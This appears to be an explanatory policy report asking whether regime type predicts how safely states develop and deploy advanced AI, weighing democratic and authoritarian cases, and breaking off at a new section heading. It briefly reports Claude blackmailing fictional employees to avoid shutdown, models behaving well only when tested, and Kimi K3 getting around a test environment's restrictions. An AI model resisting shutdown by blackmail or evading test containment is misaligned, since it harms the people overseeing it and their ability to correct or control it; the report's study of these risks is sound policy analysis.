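# Does regime type predict how safely a state would develop and deploy advanced AI?

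## What "regime type" and "safe" AI mean

Political scientists use "regime type" to mean how a state chooses and constrains its rulers. It ranges from full democracy, where voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it, to closed autocracy, where neither can happen. Whether regime type predicts how safely a state would develop and deploy advanced AI is disputed in AI policy. "Advanced AI" here means systems at least as capable as the best now in use, including systems that outperform people at most intellectual work.

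Much AI policy depends on whether regime type predicts safety, though people arguing about policy often leave their answer unstated. One example is the claim that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI. A developer hurrying to protect a lead has less time for testing. Some people accept that risk for the sake of national interest, and others because they expect a democracy to handle the technology better than an autocracy would. If that expectation is wrong, only national interest supports keeping the lead, and a negotiated slowdown looks more attractive. If it is right, a slowdown that lets an autocracy catch up could leave everyone worse off.

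In this report, a democracy is a state whose rulers can lose power in free, contested elections. A liberal democracy also has courts, a legislature and a press that constrain the rulers. An autocracy, or authoritarian state, is one whose rulers cannot lose power in free elections.

### Measuring regime type

The most detailed measure comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. More than 4,200 scholars and country experts rate particular institutions in each country for each year, on questions such as how hard the government censors the press or whether the legislature can investigate the executive. A statistical model turns the ratings into scores, with a margin of error for each. *Democracy Report 2026*, the project's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), relies mostly on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from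 0 to 1. The index combines an electoral part (clean elections, the right to vote, elected officials who hold real power, freedom of expression and association) with a liberal part (checks by courts and legislature, civil liberties, the rule of law).

The electoral part has its own index. Half of the score is a weighted average of five components and the other half is their product (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg 2018, *Regimes of the World (RoW)*). Because of the product, one very low component can sharply reduce the score of a country that does well on the other four. Suppose a country scores 0.9 on all five components, weighted equally for simplicity. The average is 0.9, the product is about 0.59, and the index is about 0.75. If freedom of expression falls to 0.2 and the other four stay the same, the average drops only to 0.76, but the product drops to 0.13 and the index to about 0.45.

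Lührmann and colleagues also used the scores to sort countries into four categories, because many research questions need them. A country counts as a democracy if experts rate its elections above 2, on a scale from 0 to 4, both for real multiparty competition and for being free and fair, and if its electoral index exceeds 0.5. It counts as a liberal democracy, rather than an electoral one, if it also scores above 3 for transparent law enforcement, access to justice for men, and access to justice for women, and above 0.8 on the liberal part of the index. All other countries are autocracies, which are electoral if they hold elections for the chief executive and legislature that are multiparty at least on paper, and closed otherwise.

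Countries whose error margin straddles a line between categories go into a "grey zone". For 2025, Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, but say the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators, in a commentary printed with the report, call the breakpoints arbitrary and warn that countries in the same category may be quite dissimilar. For example, Canada and Nigeria are both electoral democracies, but in 2025 Canada scored 0.74 on the Liberal Democracy Index and Nigeria 0.31. Singapore, an electoral autocracy, scored higher than Nigeria, at 0.36.

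Before V-Dem, the usual measure was the Polity score, which runs from -10 to 10. According to Our World in Data's *Democracy Index*, the score is based on whether open, competitive elections choose the chief executive, how far institutions constrain that executive, and whether political participation is competitive. Polity's makers suggest treating scores of 6 and above as democracy, -6 and below as autocracy, and those in between as "anocracy", a mixed form. Polity is narrower than V-Dem and has no item for press freedom. Lührmann and colleagues point out that it gives the United States a perfect 10 for 1900 to 1919, when most American women could not vote; their own scheme classifies the country as an electoral autocracy in those years. The annual series ends in 2018, according to the QoG Institute's *Polity V Annual Time-Series, 1800-2018*, so it doesn't cover the years in which AI became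 a matter of state policy.

Other scholars classify countries as either democratic or not. In *A Complete Dataset of Political Regimes, 1800-2007*, Boix, Miller and Rosato count a country as democratic if it meets conditions for both contestation (free and fair elections choose its leaders) and participation (only a majority of men need the vote). This method is less nuanced but covers a long period, and an updated version of the dataset includes 222 countries from 1800 to 2020.

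None of this distinguishes between kinds of autocracy, except by whether they hold elections. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) classifies autocracies by whether power lies with a ruling party, the army, a royal family or a single leader. In the last case, the personalist regime, one person controls policy and appointments without real checks from a party or an army. The paper's data set covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, and about half of the regime changes in it replaced one autocracy with another. A scale from democratic to autocratic could miss many of those changes. Who holds power matters for AI because a politburo that can overrule its leader and a dictator whom nobody dares contradict may make very different decisions about a dangerous AI system.

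These schemes agree for most countries in most years. Lührmann and colleagues found that their scheme matched Polity on 92% of country-years, Boix and colleagues' scheme on 91% and Geddes and colleagues' on 90%. But the cases where they disagree include some very large countries.

India is the largest country whose classification depends on the measure. According to Our World in Data, it became an electoral autocracy in 2017 on V-Dem's data, while other sources also see a decline but still consider it a democracy overall. Its V-Dem electoral index for 2025 is 0.38, well below the 0.5 cutoff and outside the grey zone. Yet its Polity score is 9 out of 10, as the V-Dem critic Babones points out in *Indian political scientists do not like Narendra Modi*. He argues that the experts who rate India dislike its prime minister. V-Dem's model can allow for a coder whose ratings are erratic, but a bias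 shared by most of a country's coders would be much harder to remove. Part of the gap probably has nothing to do with bias, however, since V-Dem counts freedom of expression and Polity does not. V-Dem estimates that 74% of the world's people live in autocracies, and counting India's 1.4 billion people as living in a democracy would bring that below 60%. A finding about democracies and AI that holds under one measure but not another should therefore not carry much weight.

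### Four ways to be unsafe

"Safe" is less precise than "regime type." People use it for at least four outcomes, and evidence about one may be of little use in assessing the others.

Many AI researchers worry most about accidents, including the extreme case of a loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop. A second danger is misuse by private actors, such as a criminal group that uses a model to break into hospital networks or a terrorist who uses one for help with a pathogen. A third is misuse by the state, which controls the police and the army and can use AI to watch its citizens, censor them, or make itself impossible to remove. The fourth is war, because AI in weapons and warning systems can shorten the time for decisions, and a government that expects a rival to pull ahead may be tempted to strike first.

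Loss of control over AI would threaten a dictator as much as anyone, so even a wholly selfish ruler has some reason to prevent it. State misuse of AI hurts the population but can benefit the ruler, who may then have little reason to prevent it. Even a sound argument that autocrats would be cautious about loss of control therefore doesn't show that they would avoid misuse.

Development covers training a system, testing it, and guarding it against theft, while deployment covers who gets to use it and for what. Some dangers arise before release, for instance if a developer loses control of a system it uses only in its own laboratory. Most states will develop little or no advanced AI. They will buy it or download an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify), so their safety record will depend almost entirely on how they use it.

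Suppose a government licenses every capable model, bans open-weight releases, and makes each user log in with a national identity number. A would-be poisoner would struggle to get help from AI there, because no company will serve an anonymous customer and the police can read the logs. But the police can also use the logs to find users who have asked how to organise a strike. The same rules that let this state do well at preventing private misuse may make it do very badly on state misuse. A neighbouring state that lets companies publish what they like and forbids the police to read user logs has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Which of the two is safer depends on which harm is meant, or on how the harms are weighed against each other.

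### What it takes to predict

If democracies had higher safety scores than other states on average, that would not by itself show that regime type matters, because democracies also tend to be richer, and wealth pays for inspectors, engineers and spare parts. Wealth would then be a confounder, a third factor that influences both regime type and safety and so can make one appear to affect the other. State capacity, the government's ability to make and enforce rules, is another likely confounder.

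A made-up example shows how large the illusion can be. Let every rich state score 70 and every poor state 40, whatever its regime, and let eight of ten democracies be rich but only three of ten autocracies. The democracies then average 64 and the autocracies 49. The gap of 15 points comes entirely from wealth, and it disappears as soon as one compares rich states with rich states and poor with poor. Researchers usually make that comparison with a regression, an equation along these lines:

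safety = a + b × democracy + c × wealth + d × state capacity + error

Here *b* is the gap that remains between democracies and autocracies of equal wealth and capacity. In the made-up example it is zero.

Controls can also make *b* too small. If democracy itself makes countries richer or their officials more competent, holding wealth and capacity constant removes part of democracy's effect. No statistical method settles which way the causes run. The controlled comparison is still more useful for deciding who should lead in AI, because we already know how rich and well organised the United States and China are and want to know whether regime type helps predict safety beyond that.

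The gap between regime types also has to be large relative to the variation within each type. Suppose democracies score 5 points higher after controls, and scores within each type are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20. A randomly chosen democracy would then outscore a randomly chosen autocracy about 57% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. With a gap of 30 points, it would do so about 86% of the time. Both gaps could be statistically significant in a study of enough countries, but only the larger one would help much in predicting a particular state's score.

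Selection effects can also distort comparisons between regime types. A selection effect is a pattern caused by which cases occur or get recorded, rather than by the factor under study. If a democracy has ten accidents and its newspapers report nine, while an autocracy has twenty and admits to five, the autocracy will look nearly twice as safe on record when it is actually half as safe. In AI, selection also occurs because only states with a great deal of money, talent and computing power get near the frontier. The states whose conduct matters most are therefore an unusual sample of either regime type.

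### Two countries, and mostly companies

Nearly all of the most capable AI systems currently come from the United States and China, so questions about "democracies" and "autocracies" are often about those two countries. Nord and colleagues scored China 0.04 on the Liberal Democracy Index for 2025, among the lowest in the world, and the United States 0.57, which now makes it an electoral democracy and no longer a liberal one. The two also differ in income, history, legal tradition and position in the AI race, so comparing them directly cannot isolate the effect of regime type. Doing that requires looking at other countries and other technologies, then asking how much of the evidence applies to advanced AI.

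The other complication is that private companies, rather than governments, build most of these systems in both countries. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Their chief executives are unelected in both countries. A careful company in an autocracy could well run a safer laboratory than a careless one in a democracy, and the regime scores would not reflect the difference.

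Regime type can still matter, but an argument that it does has to explain how elections, courts or a free press would change what happens inside a company, or inside the ministry or army that is its customer. A government can pass a safety law or decline to, and a court can strike the law down. An engineer who sees a hazard may be able to tell a newspaper, or may go to prison for trying. Ministries and armies also buy AI and decide for themselves how to use it.

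## The case that democracies would handle AI more safely

The argument for democracies has four parts. Free debate exposes hazards early enough to address them. Courts, newspapers and voters punish carelessness. Rulers who can lose office are less able to turn AI on their own citizens. And a democracy that is well ahead in AI has time for safety work that it would skip in a close race. Debate and punishment mainly help prevent accidents, elections mainly help prevent repression, and a lead should help with both.

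Bill Drexel and several co-authors at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, have argued at length that democracies would handle AI more safely. So have Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nearly all of them have China in mind when they write about autocracy.

### Accidents

In a democracy, an engineer who discovers that a new model behaves well only when it can tell it is being tested can warn a manager and, if the manager does nothing, a journalist or a legislator. Engineers at other companies can then learn of the problem and check their own models. Companies sometimes publish such findings themselves. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude that it was about to be shut down, and Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees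 who controlled the switch. Anthropic publicised the result and found that other leading companies' models often did the same. Amodei favours publishing such results because other developers can then watch for the problem. A company in an autocracy could also publish them, but its engineers would have to guess which findings the government would tolerate.

In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), Drexel and Kelley argue that the danger of AI accidents is most severe in China. They blame what they call "disaster amnesia". The Chinese government censors news of accidents and understates the deaths, so the public never learns how badly a new technology can go wrong and has little chance to demand better rules. Business owners get away with carelessness, and people stay enthusiastic about the next technology. As evidence of this enthusiasm, they cite a 2022 Ipsos survey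 in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. In the United States, they say, disasters alarm the public, which leads to safety measures. Ohio legislators were working on new rules within months of the February 2023 derailment that sent a plume of toxic chemicals over East Palestine.

Drexel and Kelley argue that censorship also does damage inside the government. Officials who report bad news put their careers at risk, so they suppress it, and small problems grow. Their examples include Chernobyl and the SARS outbreak of 2002, which the Chinese government covered up for about four months. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley added that Chinese whistleblowers have essentially no protection and rarely reach a wide public. An engineer who spoke up would therefore risk a great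 deal for a small chance of changing anything.

The survey is weaker evidence than it looks. Drexel and Kelley themselves suggest that Chinese people are optimistic because their country escaped poverty during a period of fast technical progress, so they associate the two. A country that had grown as quickly under elected governments might be just as keen on AI. Kelley also said in the interview that optimism alone doesn't make China more dangerous. The cover-ups are better evidence because they show how officials behaved when they knew something had gone wrong.

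Drexel and Kelley respond to two objections. The first is that China has been more willing than the United States to regulate AI, but they reply that much of this regulation exists to keep companies obedient and to suppress information that threatens the regime. The second is that Chinese developers trail American ones and so build less dangerous systems, but they reply that a lagging developer can steal or copy a foreign model and strip out its safety features. They concede that the United States, as the pioneer, runs a high risk of damaging failures.

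That concession is important because a country whose projects are riskier can still have fewer accidents. In an invented example where each Chinese project is twice as likely to go wrong as an American one, but American companies run four times as many projects, two-thirds of the accidents would be American. The risk per project is probably the better guide to who should lead, since many of the projects would move too if another country took the lead.

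In CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), Drexel and Withers wrote of the "outsized likelihood" of AI catastrophes originating in China, citing the Chinese Communist Party's push to speed up AI, its record of mismanaging crises, and its censorship of information about accidents. They define a catastrophe as an event that requires the highest level of state response and whose effects are at first unmanageable or mismanaged. On that definition, a government that handles crises badly will have more catastrophes even if its companies have no more accidents than anyone else's. That's a reasonable way to count, but it puts a lot of weight on what happens after something goes wrong. A slow and secretive response would make a leaked pathogen or a failing power grid much worse. The response would matter less if an AI system escaped its operators' control and did its damage within hours, before any government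 could react.

The push to speed up AI has less to do with regime type than censorship or bad crisis management does. Drexel and Kelley say that ambitious challengers often take more risks than established leaders, which should be as true of a democracy that has fallen behind. Drexel's *Promethean Rivalry* (CNAS, 2025) again calls China's deficient safety culture (the habits by which organisations notice and correct hazards) probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk, despite the government's regulations, and concludes that the United States should speed up and extend its lead as far as it can. To those who fear that racing makes AI less safe, Drexel replies that the race is already under way and nobody has a better feasible option. Perhaps so, but if democracies race too, the argument that they would have fewer accidents rests mostly on censorship and bad crisis management in authoritarian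 states.

Publicity also helps only if carelessness has consequences. American courts can make a leading AI developer pay. Jeffrey Ding notes in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026) that Anthropic recently reached a $1.5 billion settlement over accusations that it had pirated half a million books. That was a copyright case, but someone harmed by a reckless release could sue too. California and New York have also passed laws, with Anthropic's support, that require large developers to be open about their safety practices.

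Legal and political pressure on AI companies has limits. A company can't pay more in damages than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once an accident is large enough to bankrupt it. Voters and legislators also tend to act after a disaster, as they did in Ohio. That is fine for accidents a society can survive and learn from, but to prevent a permanent loss of control, a democracy would have to act on warnings alone. Amodei complains that the money to be made from AI has led American policymakers to largely reject even chip export controls and modest regulation.

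### Repression

A dictator needs other people to carry out repression. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and a secret police force can listen to only so many phone calls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, argues that this dependence has always limited authoritarian rule and that powerful AI may remove that limit. It points to Xinjiang, the region in western China where security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications.

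Amodei expects much worse from more capable systems. A swarm of armed drones could follow every citizen. An AI that could read all of a country's electronic messages might list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. He also worries about propaganda from an AI companion that has learned about its user over many years, and about AI good enough at strategy to serve a ruler as a "virtual Bismarck".

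In a democracy, a leader who tried to use AI to seize or entrench power would have to face the courts and the next election. Amodei doesn't think that is enough. In his ranking of the actors who might try, the Chinese Communist Party comes first and democracies that are competitive in AI come second, ahead of both AI companies and other non-democratic countries with large data centres. Democracies have safeguards that keep the army and the intelligence services from turning on the population, but a government could get around them with AI tools that need very few people to operate. Amodei adds that some democracies are already letting these safeguards erode.

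Amodei therefore wants limits on what democracies do with AI. They should use it for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". That rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. Fully autonomous weapons and AI strategists are harder cases, because a democracy might need them to defend itself, and he asks for close scrutiny of them, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. Existing law may be inadequate. In the United States, he says, the government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the constitution. It would once have struggled to sort through that many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out the loyalties of most citizens. Amodei would support new civil liberties legislation, and possibly a constitutional amendment.

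Elections protect citizens only while they remain free, and a government with these AI tools would be well placed to undermine that freedom. So the claim that rulers who can be voted out are less able to abuse AI depends partly on timing. It is much more reliable if limits on the tools are in place before the government has them.

Anthropic also claims that the political system in which the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for its use everywhere, and that Chinese exports of surveillance technology already help autocrats abroad. Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is sceptical. He compares the idea to the old hope that the internet would spread democracy, and notes that the American company Perplexity offered its users a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, after retraining it to remove the censorship. Drexel writes in *Promethean Rivalry* that American technology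 companies abroad, too, often accommodate authoritarian uses of technology and sometimes actively support them. If so, American leadership in AI wouldn't by itself prevent autocrats from obtaining tools of repression.

### Time to be careful

Anthropic argues that if Chinese developers match American ones or are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground. Its paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has stopped China from smuggling advanced chips or renting them in data centres abroad, and has stopped Chinese developers from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, the United States has done none of this, the gap is a few months, and authoritarian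 governments help set the rules for AI. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more. It also expects safety talks with China to go better if the lead is large.

Amodei describes democracies' lead in AI as a "buffer" they can use to build AI more carefully. He thinks chip controls could give them a few years at most, because China will eventually make its own chips.

At least one developer has used its lead to give others time to fix their systems. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected partners so that they could repair their systems. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic says that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model before an American one, the Chinese government would have had first use of it. Ding sees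 some merit in this claim because Chinese rules might require a laboratory to report software flaws to the state, but he also cites research that found the rules ambiguous.

A company with a long lead over China may still have close rivals at home, however. Suppose an American developer is 18 months ahead of the best Chinese laboratory but only two months ahead of its nearest American rival. If it spends six months on extra testing, it will still be a year ahead of China but four months behind the rival. Few companies would choose that. Amodei recognizes this problem and wants a common legal framework for companies in democracies. Without one, it is hard to see which company would use its lead over China for extra testing.

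If challengers take more risks, as Drexel and Kelley say, a wider American lead could make Chinese developers less careful, and an accident in China could harm other countries too. Ding doubts that a large American lead is necessarily safer, and thinks tighter chip controls would undermine the cooperation on safety that Anthropic says it wants. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a critique that cites both Drexel and Kelley and Amodei, American technologists are using talk of an arms race to discard the safety thresholds established in the nuclear age.

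Anthropic would profit from most of what it recommends. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would slow its Chinese competitors, and government help for exports of American AI would bring it customers. Yao Xu and Guo Borui, in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), make a similar point about a later essay in which Amodei called for compulsory testing of advanced models. Anthropic already does such testing, so the rule would burden it much less than smaller rivals. Scholars at a Chinese state university may have their own reasons to dislike American policy, but they also describe a case where national security policy hurt Anthropic. In June 2026 the US government ordered the company to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, and it had to switch them off for every customer. Anthropic's argument may still be right,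 but its interest is a good reason to check the argument against evidence from people with less at stake.

### Two claims that need different evidence

"Autocracies will have more AI accidents" and "autocracies will use AI to repress people" are separate claims that are easy to confuse. The accident claim could well be false. Testing it requires comparing how frequent and severe AI accidents are in democracies and autocracies of similar wealth and state capacity.

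The repression claim is closer to true by definition. Censorship lowers a country's V-Dem score, so a government that used AI to silence its critics could be classified as an autocracy as a result. Finding that low-scoring states repress more therefore adds little. The questions that need evidence are how much worse AI makes repression, whether it spreads to other countries, and whether democracies will keep to limits like the ones Amodei proposes.

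Surveillance in Xinjiang is not evidence of how well a Chinese laboratory tests its models, because a government can run a cruel system with great technical care. Someone who worries mainly about permanent tyranny could reasonably want democracies to lead even if Chinese laboratories were safer. If the main worry is loss of control, the case for democracies leading depends on their being better at preventing accidents. If they aren't, racing to stay ahead might increase the risk of losing control in order to reduce the risk of tyranny.

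### What the argument depends on

The whole case needs most of the following to be true:

- Warnings about dangerous AI get out sooner in democracies and reach people who can act on them.
- Lawsuits, bad press and legislation make AI companies more careful before a catastrophe, as well as after one.
- China's record of cover-ups and accidents is due to its form of government more than to its income, its speed of growth or its position as a challenger.
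- Courts and elections will still restrain democratic governments once a handful of people can run the tools of surveillance and force.
- The country that leads in AI has real influence over how other countries use it.
- Chip controls and similar measures can produce a lead of a year or more.
- Developers in the leading country will use that time for safety work, and those in second place won't cut corners to catch up.

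## The case that an authoritarian state could be more cautious

A dictator who loses power may end up in prison, in exile or dead, while a president who loses an election usually retires. A ruling party that wants above all to stay in power therefore has reason to fear anything it can't control, and losing control of AI would be an extreme case. The party might also fear a company that owned a very powerful AI system, or a rival faction that got hold of one.

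Such a party can also act on its fear quickly. It can license developers, put inspectors in their offices or stop a training run, and no legislature or court is likely to prevent it. Investors matter less to it too. In 2025 private investors put about $286 billion into AI in the United States and about $12 billion in China, so an American government that halted the leading developers would make a much larger number of powerful people poorer. The party can also accept slower growth for years because it has no election to win. A democratic government might wait for a leak and a public outcry, and by then a system could already have escaped its operators' control.

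### Shih's argument

Victor Shih, who directs the 21st Century China Center at the University of California, San Diego, made a version of this argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Xi Jinping's paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*. Shih pointed to a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier he expects to oversee any large Chinese AI effort. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding said that China should invest in AI but couldn't go all out without knowing what the brakes were. Shih thinks American companies, with one or two exceptions, are simply trying to reach human-level AI as soon as possible.

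He attributes the difference to the Chinese Communist Party's fear that someone, abroad or in its own ranks, will use AI to usurp its power. He expects that in every government agency and company that uses advanced AI, the Party will designate people who can stop the AI if necessary. He is "all but certain" that DeepSeek already has such a person or team, because every major Chinese internet company does. He infers this from how the Party manages the internet and offers no direct evidence about DeepSeek.

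Shih says that Xi Jinping, China's leader, spends about 270 days a year in policy meetings, that professors who lecture to the Politburo (the Party's top 25 or so officials) face unscripted questions, and that what Xi says afterwards becomes policy. A scientist who convinced Xi that a kind of AI was too dangerous could change the country's course very quickly.

Nobody else could impose caution if Xi were unconvinced of the need for it. He chairs the groups that now make most decisions, and their other members rarely dare to disagree with him. According to Shih, Xi cares about technology mainly because he wants to win the competition with the United States.

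Shih also doubts that fear of losing power leads to good policy. He blames the Party's repeated mistakes on its instinct to protect its power even when its survival isn't at stake. He thinks the Party will forgo a measure that would save lives if it would also make scientists more independent. AI safety could easily present the same choice. Independent researchers who could test any model and publish the results would make AI safer, but they would also be a source of authority outside the Party.

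### Chips and jobs

Some people who worry more about losing control of AI than about Chinese power extend Shih's argument. They say China may be more willing than the United States to slow down, because it accepts delays for the sake of other priorities even though it is behind in AI. As evidence, they cite China's reluctance to buy American chips and its court rulings on workers replaced by AI.

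In December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would license exports of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, to China (Brookings, *If superintelligence isn't imminent*). Chinese officials were reluctant to let their companies buy it. A government that wanted the best AI as soon as possible would presumably have taken every chip on offer, so Beijing must have put something else first, most likely building its own chip industry. Every H200 a Chinese company buys is a sale Huawei loses, and Washington could cut off the supply again. Accepting slower progress to avoid depending on a rival is patient, but it has little to do with the dangers of AI. If the policy works, it will also weaken American chip controls, which are probably the strongest outside limit on Chinese AI.

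The labour rulings are closer to the argument from regime survival. Chinese courts have ruled that a company can't dismiss workers just because AI can do their jobs, and the government has publicised the rulings. A company that has to keep paying the worker saves less by using AI, so it may buy less of it, which would reduce developers' income. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes how fear of mass unemployment has spread over two years from ordinary people to, as far as outsiders can tell, high-level officials. Those officials also worry about the public's fear. The government faces no election but is reacting to discontent, much as the argument predicts.

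But the rulings only slow the use of AI in workplaces. They do not stop a laboratory from training a dangerous system, and they do not mean that Beijing wants less AI in the economy. In 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to deploy AI applications across 90% of large parts of the economy within five years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

### The crackdown on technology companies

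The Chinese state's treatment of its technology industry between 2020 and 2022 is better evidence that it can stop powerful companies. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes this period in detail. The authorities suspended the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, at the last minute, and fined the online retailer Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. They opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States, and they wrecked a for-profit tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. State entities also took board seats at some companies. It's hard to imagine an American government doing all this in two years and getting it past the courts.

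The reasons for the crackdown had little to do with dangerous technology. Singer and Sheehan connect it to Xi's campaign against inequality in the technology industry, his push for self-reliance and a wider tightening of political control. They also think the Party felt it could accept the damage, because the economy grew by 8.4% in 2021 and many in the Party believed China had caught up with the United States in important areas of AI.

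The situation changed in late 2022, when ChatGPT showed that Chinese developers were behind and new American export controls threatened their supply of chips. China's economic growth for the year fell to 3.1%, and people protested in the streets against the government's COVID lockdowns. By June 2023 youth unemployment was 21.3%.

The Chinese government's rules for generative AI softened accordingly. A draft in April 2023 required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all of a model's inputs and outputs, a standard no developer could have met. Scholars published criticisms, and companies including Baidu lobbied quietly. The final version, in July, adopted many of their suggestions. The government also delayed its plans for a comprehensive AI law. Zhang Linghan, a leading legal scholar, titled an analysis of the change "Failing to develop is the greatest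 threat to security," which was already a common phrase in Party circles.

Singer and Sheehan see a cycle in which the Party tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels weak. If they are right, Chinese caution will be weakest when China is behind, which is also when its developers are most tempted to cut corners. China might be stricter once it had taken the lead, so the pattern gives some support to the view that a China in the lead would be safer than one trying to catch up. But the pattern rests on very few cycles, and the Party's strictness in the last one was mostly about money and information.

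The reversal also weakens the claim that an autocracy can ignore investors and voters. Even without an election to win in 2023, the Party needed jobs and growth to keep the public quiet, and companies that could compete with OpenAI. A long halt to AI development would put it under the same pressure.

### What the Party would want to stop

When Patel asked what would make someone at DeepSeek pull the plug, Shih's first example was material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, spreading faster than the censors could handle. Singer and Sheehan report that when the internet regulator audited AI companies, it focused on whether their models answered politically sensitive questions appropriately. A model could pass that audit even if it would help someone make a pathogen or behaved well only during tests. In her *Straits Times* column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026),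 Catherine Thorbecke writes that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart, and that rogue AI is a more distant worry.

Censorship could still help safety, because once a company has staff with the authority to shut a model down, they can do it for any reason. Chinese officials have also begun to take loss of control seriously, at least on paper. Regulators have included it in their safety frameworks since 2024, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, carried a warning that AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. But the article didn't call for slowing down, as jacquesthibs points out in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

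When Amodei called in September 2026 for slower AI development and tighter chip controls on China, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson dismissed his essay as "fearmongering". Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) argue in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that officials objected mainly to what Amodei said about China. Some influential members of China's AI policy community privately told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were interested in slowing down. Most of the wider community was sceptical, so Chinese opinion may not be so far from American opinion.

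Open-weight models are the biggest problem for the idea that the Party is cautious about AI. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can switch it off, as a company could if the model ran only on its own servers. The Chinese state lets developers publish the weights of many of their best models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) says the government could certainly stop this, so officials must have found the risk of releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. In August 2026 Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

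Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy. Chinese internet users have to verify their identities, the state watches the large platforms, and developers train some political discipline into the models. Running the most capable models at full capacity can also take hardware worth millions of dollars. He thinks officials are probably right to be confident that they have the domestic internet under control. But he considers it entirely possible that cyberattacks on Chinese interests would lead to a clampdown.

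If Webster is right, a party that cares only about its own power will guard against threats to that power and may be careless about other dangers. An open-weight model that helps criminals attack hospitals in Brazil does not endanger the Party. Losing control of AI might, but the Party will guard against that only if officials believe in the risk beforehand.

The restrictions Beijing has considered this year are mostly meant to keep valuable technology at home. In July, officials discussed export limits and tougher penalties for AI theft with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). In October, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies. Within days, DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed the registration that lets them release models openly and license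 them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

### The power to halt

The power to halt a project helps only if someone notices the danger and tells the people in charge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors notice 70% of dangerous models, report half of those they notice because bad news can end a career, and the leadership acts on 80% of reports. The state then stops 28% of dangerous models. If the leadership acted on every report, the state would stop 35%. If inspectors instead reported 90% of what they noticed and the leadership still acted on 80% of reports, it would stop about 50%. The argument for authoritarian caution is strongest on the leadership's power to act, but in this example more honest reporting would stop more dangerous models than greater decisiveness would.

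Democracies can also act faster than the argument assumes. A US order issued on 12 June 2026 made Anthropic switch off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. It covered even the company's own foreign employees (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic called the rationale wrong but complied. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Also in June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners at the administration's request (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Limit New AI Model Releases To Trump-Approved Users*).

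These interventions concerned cybersecurity and foreign access, and the one against Anthropic lasted less than three weeks. They don't show that Washington would stop a model because it was hard to control. But there is no publicly known case of Beijing ordering a Chinese developer to withhold a capable model on safety grounds.

Such an order would be the best evidence for authoritarian caution, especially if the model gave politically acceptable answers and withholding it set China back in the race. An order to abandon a training run would be better still. A company's own decision would be weaker evidence. In December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approval to release the weights of a model already approved for its online service, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). If DeepSeek withholds a model under that policy, outsiders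 may not be able to tell whether the state was involved.

Beijing may already have stopped a dangerous model without telling anyone, so the lack of a known case is weaker evidence that it hasn't than it would be in the United States, where the order to Anthropic was in the news within a day. But secret caution would do little to slow the race, since American developers and officials can't respond to restraint they don't know about.

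## The case that rivalry and secrecy matter more than regime type

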